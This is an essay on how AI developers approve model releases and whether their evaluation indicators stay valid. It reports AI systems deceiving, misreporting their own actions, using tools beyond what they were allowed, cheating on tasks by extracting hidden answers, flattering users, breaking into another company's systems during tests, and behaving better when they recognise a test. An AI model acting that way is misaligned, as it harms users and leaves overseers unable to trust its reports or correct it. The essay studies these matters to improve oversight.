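AgentScore has much better evidence about outcomes, but it scores patients, not AI systems. On eight hospital prediction tasks, its unit-weighted checklists averaged an AUC of 71%, compared with 72% for logistic regression and 68% for FasterRisk, a program whose scorecards can have unequal and negative points.

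Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also asked 18 clinicians to compare checklists from AgentScore and FasterRisk. In 85% of the comparisons the clinicians thought AgentScore's were closer to the reasoning in medical guidelines, in 71% they found them easier to use at the bedside, and in 81% they would rather deploy them. These figures measure preference rather than accuracy, because the researchers told the clinicians to assume that both programs predicted equally well. They suggest that professionals like short lists of equally weighted items, so a release committee might be more willing to follow a scorecard of that kind.

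## How AI releases are approved in practice

The companies that build the most capable AI models set thresholds, test whether a model has reached one, and leave senior people to interpret the results. They don't add up marks and compare the total with a cut-off. Each company describes its thresholds in a safety framework, a public document that names the dangers the company tests for and the protections it promises. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

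### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI once rated its models on what it called a Scorecard. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It rated each model before and after adding protections, and could release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower in every area. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o borderline medium in persuasion and low in the other three areas, which made the model medium overall.

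OpenAI's scorecard required a model to pass in every category and did not add up the ratings. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and critical as 4, a model with one critical rating and three low ones totals 7, while a model rated medium in all four categories totals 8. A sum would therefore rank the first model as safer, but OpenAI's rule blocked it and allowed the second.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, and covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, treats the loss of the lower levels as a drawback because they helped people compare how dangerous different models were. A harmless model and one just short of High now get the same rating.

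A decision under this version has four steps.

1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has reached a level. It can ask for more evidence first, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.
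3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a second report on the protections, and the group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release the model. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Unlike a cut-off, an indicative threshold doesn't settle the question, because the group's finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a level, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. The company has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than taking an unnecessary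 precaution, and the same reasoning leads to a strict cut-off on a scorecard.

Judgment matters even more in the third step, because the framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the second version, argues that the framework says so little about the level of assurance required that it "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, since two honest people could agree on every fact in a report on protections and still disagree about whether the model passes.

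The Safety Advisory Group also has limited independence, because the chief executive or a deputy appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without it. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major releases. But the framework doesn't require anyone to count how often leaders reject the group's advice, or to check how those releases turn out, as European banks must do for loans with overridden ratings.

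If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer, and judges that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also began as a set of gates. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to apply stricter protections. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board before release. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they could cause harm, which protections it has in place, and how much risk it thinks remains. People judge the remaining risk by weighing the evidence, without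 a formula.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most automated tests of AI research ability that Anthropic couldn't use them to show the model was below the next threshold. According to the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

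The employees Anthropic surveys see the model fail every day, so their opinion is worth having. But they also work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders can't easily check their answers. The survey would be more useful if Anthropic asked each employee for a probability and compared the forecasts with what the model was doing three months later.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework define "Critical Capability Levels" and lower alert thresholds meant to give early warning. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the protections are good enough, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

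All three companies have gates, and at each company people decide whether a model has reached one and whether the protections are adequate. None of the companies adds the results into a total score. Gates suit dangers like these, but people still combine several measurements into one verdict, and in other fields formulas have often done that better than experts. No one has tested whether a fixed rule would do it better for AI models.

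### The GPT-4o update

Most releases that go wrong will never trigger these checks. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A separate launch review looks for ordinary faults, and OpenAI described one failure of that review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

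Before the launch, automated tests were favourable and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that could confirm or dispel their concern. It launched the version based on the users' reactions and later said that this was the wrong decision.

This one case can't establish that intuition works better than measurement. We would need to know how often testers also felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about one update in three, a company that held back every such update would hold back a lot of harmless ones.

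A scorecard wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake either. One based on the automated tests and the user trial would have approved the update, because those results were all good. A scorecard that also included the testers' rating would have given it a fixed weight that nobody could reduce on the day of the decision, and a large enough weight could have stopped the launch.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them precisely. The second change could allow testers' concerns to block a release. It also makes the company's record of those concerns more important, because a requirement based on testers' impressions is easy to waive and hard to check.

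### GPT-6 Astra

The decision on GPT-6 Astra was closer to the process the frameworks describe. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, during a test, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its controls.

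On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model it had rated that high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. The model had a perfect score on a public benchmark, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer security flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on well-protected software, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI based the rating on all of this evidence and gave no score that would have decided it alone.

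The release then depended on the protections, for which there were more numbers.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests for forbidden cyber help that used tricks to get around its rules | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

Both results are large improvements, but neither is enough for approval by itself. If every tricky request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further layers that are supposed to catch what the model doesn't refuse. The second result depends on the number of tests, which *Path to Astra* doesn't report. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

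OpenAI judged the protections sufficient and released Astra that month with restrictions. A small group of testers had access to its advanced cyber abilities at first, and OpenAI planned to widen access later for defensive work. The general version came with monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI warned users about this but gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how it weighed false alarms against missed misuse.

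The order of events is harder to defend. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at Critical until it had specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused some work and says it restarted its largest training run on 28 August only after new requirements were in place. But it was still rewriting the framework when it announced the Critical rating four days later. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the rewrite in August, and the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

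The public learned from a single document both what the standard was and that Astra had met it. OpenAI could reply that *Path to Astra* specifies the protections and that the pauses show it was prepared to wait. But a company that wants outsiders to trust its approval process should publish the standard before it has a model awaiting approval.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

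Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately. The model also used external tools and services without asking for permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

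TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points. She also said that anything to do with safety and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend) involves a trade-off.

The result looks like that of a gate, a standard the model had to meet however capable it was. The model might well have passed on a total score that included ability. The gate probably worked as it should, because an agent that needs less supervision does more damage when it exceeds its authority and misreports what it did. But "didn't quite" suggests that the decision was close, and Jain's quoted remarks give no figures for the standard or how far the model fell short of it. We can't tell whether OpenAI set a limit beforehand or decided after seeing the results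 that they weren't good enough.

OpenAI kept the base model for future versions and planned to find the cause of the problem and retrain for better behaviour. It later released other models from the same series, including GPT-6.1 Sol. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, still described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back.

As with any refusal, nobody will learn whether this one was right, but it is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a valuable product. This matters because an approval process that never refuses anything can't have much effect on what gets released.

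### What outside evaluators add

External testers can find faults that staff missed, and they have less reason to want a release. But they advise the company and don't vote on releases. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing when the company decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the finished model, to a version without the usual safety restrictions, and to the model's written reasoning. METR (2026) begins its account by warning that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR was right to disclose this, but readers still can't know what the report would have contained if OpenAI's approval had not been required.

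In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The company announced the first four in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

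The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

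Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint to NPR, the American public radio network. She thinks the evaluators have very narrow access, and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reprints the report and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

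Von Arx's point about messages matters especially for approval decisions. In the GPT-4o case, the useful warning was an informal remark by testers, which an evaluator who saw only test results would probably have missed. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. They may improve the evidence that reaches the Safety Advisory Group, but they don't give anyone outside OpenAI the power to stop a release.

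Other outsiders grade the companies themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and put OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with external testers. Both are scorecards of companies' documents and practices, and neither gives a probability that a particular release will cause harm.

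The index came out in July 2026, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove that the grade was wrong, since the company with the best process can still have an accident. But a good grade for process, like any other indicator, needs checking against outcomes.

### What the law adds

The law mostly requires developers to write down how they decide whether to release a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. Neither law requires a government licence before a release, though the EU can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model afterwards.

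OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for these two sets of rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also commits OpenAI to document why each model's remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. This could be the most useful requirement for judging approvals, because it makes the company write down in advance what would prove its justification wrong. It would be more useful if it also required a probability.

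Courts may go further. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, Engadget reported in September. In November, California sued the company. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. If the cases go ahead, they might reveal internal records of how OpenAI weighed its evidence, which no framework requires it to publish.

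### Approval before release

The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release decision. A review at launch cannot prevent accidents of this kind. The 2025 framework did call for protections during development at the Critical level, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI had extended its reviews to cover more of the process.

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to the public. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and at each stage it asks whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these findings, so its review seems to be optional in the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run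 of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards for the industry. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

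Using perplexity as a common measure would make it harder for each company to set its own standard. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures that OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

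### Has anyone checked past approvals?

No developer appears to have published a record that compares its past approvals with what happened afterwards. Such a record would list every release with its test results, the forecast made at the time, the decision, and any incidents in a fixed period after launch. Without one, we can't calculate the validity of any company's approval process or tell whether its forecasts are calibrated.

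OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is the closest thing to a public record of how an AI release was approved, and in it the company is unusually frank about what it knew and why it went ahead. Companies write such accounts when something has gone wrong, though, so a collection of them would show which warnings came before failures but not how often the same warnings came before successes.

OpenAI also believes, "based on retrospective testing", that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This may well be true, but *Path to Astra* gives no figures for the test, and OpenAI already knew what the safeguards had to catch when it ran the test.

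A developer could start keeping a record of forecasts and outcomes with little extra work. OpenAI already has to assess the remaining risk in its reports on protections, and its advisory group already documents its reasoning. If each member of the group also wrote down the probability of a serious incident within six months, and someone counted the incidents using a definition fixed beforehand, the company would have its first few dozen checked forecasts within a few years. It could publish the results without revealing anything about how its models work.

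## Which indicators keep their meaning from one model to the next

A company that starts recording its forecasts and outcomes will need several years of releases to learn from, and its models will change a lot in that time. The record is useful only if a score of 4 means about the same in the third year as in the first. School examiners have a similar problem because the pupils and questions change every year, and AI developers can borrow their methods for checking exams.

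| Question | What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Does a repeated measurement agree? | Test-retest correlation: test several systems twice and correlate the two sets of scores | Systems swap places between runs |
| Does the scale still separate systems? | Share of items that every system gets right, and share that none does | Systems differ on only a few items |
| Does a score mean the same for a new model? | Results on anchor items, which stay the same in successive versions of the test | The new model gains far more on old items than on new ones |
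| Does the link to the outcome persist? | Validity in each generation of models | Validity falls |

Since 2025, several well-known benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models) have turned out to be saturated, faulty or hard to compare across models. Researchers know much less about whether benchmark scores stay linked to outcomes.

### Repeating the test

Suppose the company tests twenty assistants on 500 customer questions, then tests them again on 500 new questions. If the assistants answer about 80% correctly, chance will typically move each score by 1.8 percentage points. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the two sets of scores will correlate at about .74. If later assistants are more alike and the standard deviation is only 1 point, the correlation will be about .24, even though the test is as precise as before.

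An indicator that doesn't repeat well can't predict well either:

**Validity of the indicator = validity without measurement error × √(test-retest correlation)**

If accuracy had a validity of .5 when measured without error, its actual validity would be .43 for the first group of assistants and .24 for the second.

A model's total score can also be more stable across runs than the set of problems it solves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were solved in both. One run used the ChatGPT website and the other used Epoch's own software, which may explain part of the difference. A committee that looks at individual failures as well as the total should therefore ask for several runs.

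### Harnesses and scoring rules

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives it the tasks and records its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories.

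| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Earlier models showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded its reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again.

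ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms. A company approving a release should care more about the software its users will have, but it must then run the previous model on the same software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the gain on the same harness was still very large but much smaller than the reported one.

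Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
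|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and it judged the model's abilities from other benchmark results and the general trend. It had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested on the same harness. A rule for scoring cheating that hardly affects one model's result can therefore determine the next model's result.

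Fixing the rule beforehand would stop people from choosing the number they like, but it wouldn't make the number accurate. A scorecard should probably count cheating as failure and also report the cheating rate separately, because users will care about it too.

A bad scoring rule can reward a model that makes no judgments. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

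### Saturated and faulty tests

Suppose the company's last five assistants all answered the same 420 of its 500 questions correctly and all failed the same 30. Only the other 50 questions distinguish between them.

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

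The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test, so they aren't directly comparable, though most of the rise is surely real. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of all FrontierMath problems had errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the new version, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If correct solutions to all 19 would have been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

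Replacing a saturated test with a much harder one can leave nearly every system with a score of zero, and then the new test can't separate them either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of sixty benchmarks that found that nearly half were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

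A saturated indicator is a particular problem for unit weights. If every system scores between 98% and 99% on a test, putting the results on a common scale makes that one-point spread, much of which may be chance, count as much as a real difference on another test. The company should leave such an indicator out of the sum but can still use it as a gate, because a new model that scores 90% has a problem.

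Items that every system fails also need checking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 500 programming tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

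That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. By then the record had reached 80.9% and was rising more slowly, so someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that AI progress in programming was slowing.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed faults in 27.4% of tasks, and human engineers confirmed them in 34.1%. Yet models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, but engineers gave this as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Models probably passed other broken tasks by guessing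 or remembering requirements that the descriptions left out.

### Anchor items and leaked answers

Suppose the company keeps 200 of its old questions as anchors and writes 300 new ones. The old assistant scores 80% on the anchors and 70% on the new questions, so the new ones are harder. If the new assistant scores 85% and 78%, it has gained 5 points on the anchors and 8 on the new questions, but with so few questions the difference between those gains could easily be chance. If it instead scores 95% on the anchors and only 70% on the new questions, it was probably trained on the anchors.

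Public tests often end up in models' training data. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly after seeing only a short piece of the task description. It had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

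Private questions can show whether a leak has raised a score. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used, and Epoch keeps the other 20 private. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). OpenAI's access therefore doesn't seem to have helped the model, though the private problems may be easier.

Whenever a company changes the questions, the harness or the scoring rule, it should also rerun the previous release under the new conditions. If the old assistant's score rises by 10 points, the company should subtract 10 points from the new assistant's gain over the original score.

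### Does the link to the outcome persist?

A perfectly repeatable test may still predict nothing that users care about. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% had any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

The company could calculate an indicator's validity separately for each generation of models, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from .5 to .2, it would need outcomes for about 130 systems in each generation. It can't get that many with ten major releases a year.

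Even correlations between tests change as researchers add models. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. This suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was .02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of .5 or stronger, positive or negative.

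Another comparison paired R-Judge with a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of .41 among 18 models and .23 among 25. Chance could explain that drop, and neither test measures what happens after a release. A company with only a few past systems should put little trust in an estimate of an indicator's validity based on them, and even less in a change in that estimate.

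### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It matters because a model may behave better in a test than it does with users. In the simplest case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

**Failure rate in tests = failure rate in use × (1 − share of tests recognised)**

If an assistant misbehaves in 10% of difficult conversations with real users but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, the company will measure a failure rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, even though the assistant misbehaves with real users as often as before.

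In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that training OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive people or secretly work against their instructions reduced the share of tests in which it did so from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. It misbehaved less when the researchers made it more aware of that possibility and more when they made it less aware, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

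Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The AUC ranged from .76 to .89, and each commercial developer's newest model scored highest among that developer's models. The AUC rose from .76 to .89 for Anthropic's models, .76 to .87 for Google's, and .78 to .83 for OpenAI's.

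These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked directly. They don't show that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. Li and colleagues also found that the measurement transfers poorly between models. Questions that revealed one model's awareness of being tested could do little better than chance on another, and every model judged real conversations written by Claude models to be more natural than those written by other models.

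Researchers can instead count how often a model mentions being in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of certain deception tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above .7 for every model.

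The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is more mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering models' internal signals for awareness changed their safety-related behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings, and another in which mentioning a test had little effect on what models did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also finds that recognising tests and behaving differently in them don't always occur together.

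So a company should consider that a model's awareness of being tested may have spoiled its safety scores, without assuming that it has. The company can compare how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a model called Beam and finds similar rates, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The developers expected that exception, because the model sometimes points out that the user is trying to trick it.

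If a model suspects it is being tested just as strongly during real tasks as during tests, the tests may still represent real use well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes this point and compares its tests with records of the institute's everyday work with a coding assistant. A small company could make a similar comparison by mixing anonymised customer conversations into its tests.

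### One ability behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If one sum captures most of the variation, the benchmarks are largely measuring the same thing.

Several studies have found that one number can capture most of the variation in models' scores. In a 2024 study of 591 models, a single sum captured 66% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares that result with its own figure of 90%, for 19 models on only five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and found 75% among 156 models. Zhu found 79% among 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks, with an average correlation of .79 between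 benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to give each model a single number. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that one ability predicts a model's results on every benchmark. Epoch can then compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests and models overlap. The paper notes that one number can't describe a model fully, and cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

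Part of the common ability reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from about 75% to 60%. A single factor therefore describes the differences between models released around the same time less well than it describes the differences across the full set. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a missing benchmark score slightly better than one did, though only with some statistical methods.

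If ten benchmarks in a scorecard with unit weights correlate .79 with one another, their sum predicts only as well as 1.2 independent indicators of the same quality. The benchmarks also outweigh the other indicators. Suppose the company adds a red-teamer's rating that has a validity of .5 and no correlation with the benchmarks, and the benchmarks are uncorrelated with complaints. The total of all eleven then has a validity of only .055. If the company first averages the ten benchmarks into one indicator and puts it on the common scale, the total has a validity of .35.

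### Safety scores that track capability

Many safety benchmarks also measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on several dozen language models in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They used principal component analysis to give each model a capability score, then correlated it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Around half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

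| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | .33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks | −.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −.67 |
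| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was .68. More capable models tended to score higher on tests of ethical knowledge but lower on tests of whether they avoid flattering users. Ren and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably guess from a benchmark's name or purpose how its scores will relate to capability.

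An indicator can also come to measure capability as models improve. ANLI is a set of language puzzles that its designers chose because they fooled the models of the time. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was .82. A company that had used it for years to measure resistance to attack would have ended up with another measure of general ability.

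The choice of scoring rule also matters here. When Ren and colleagues scored models' confidence in their answers with the Brier score, the scores correlated .96 with accuracy. With a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was .20. The Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

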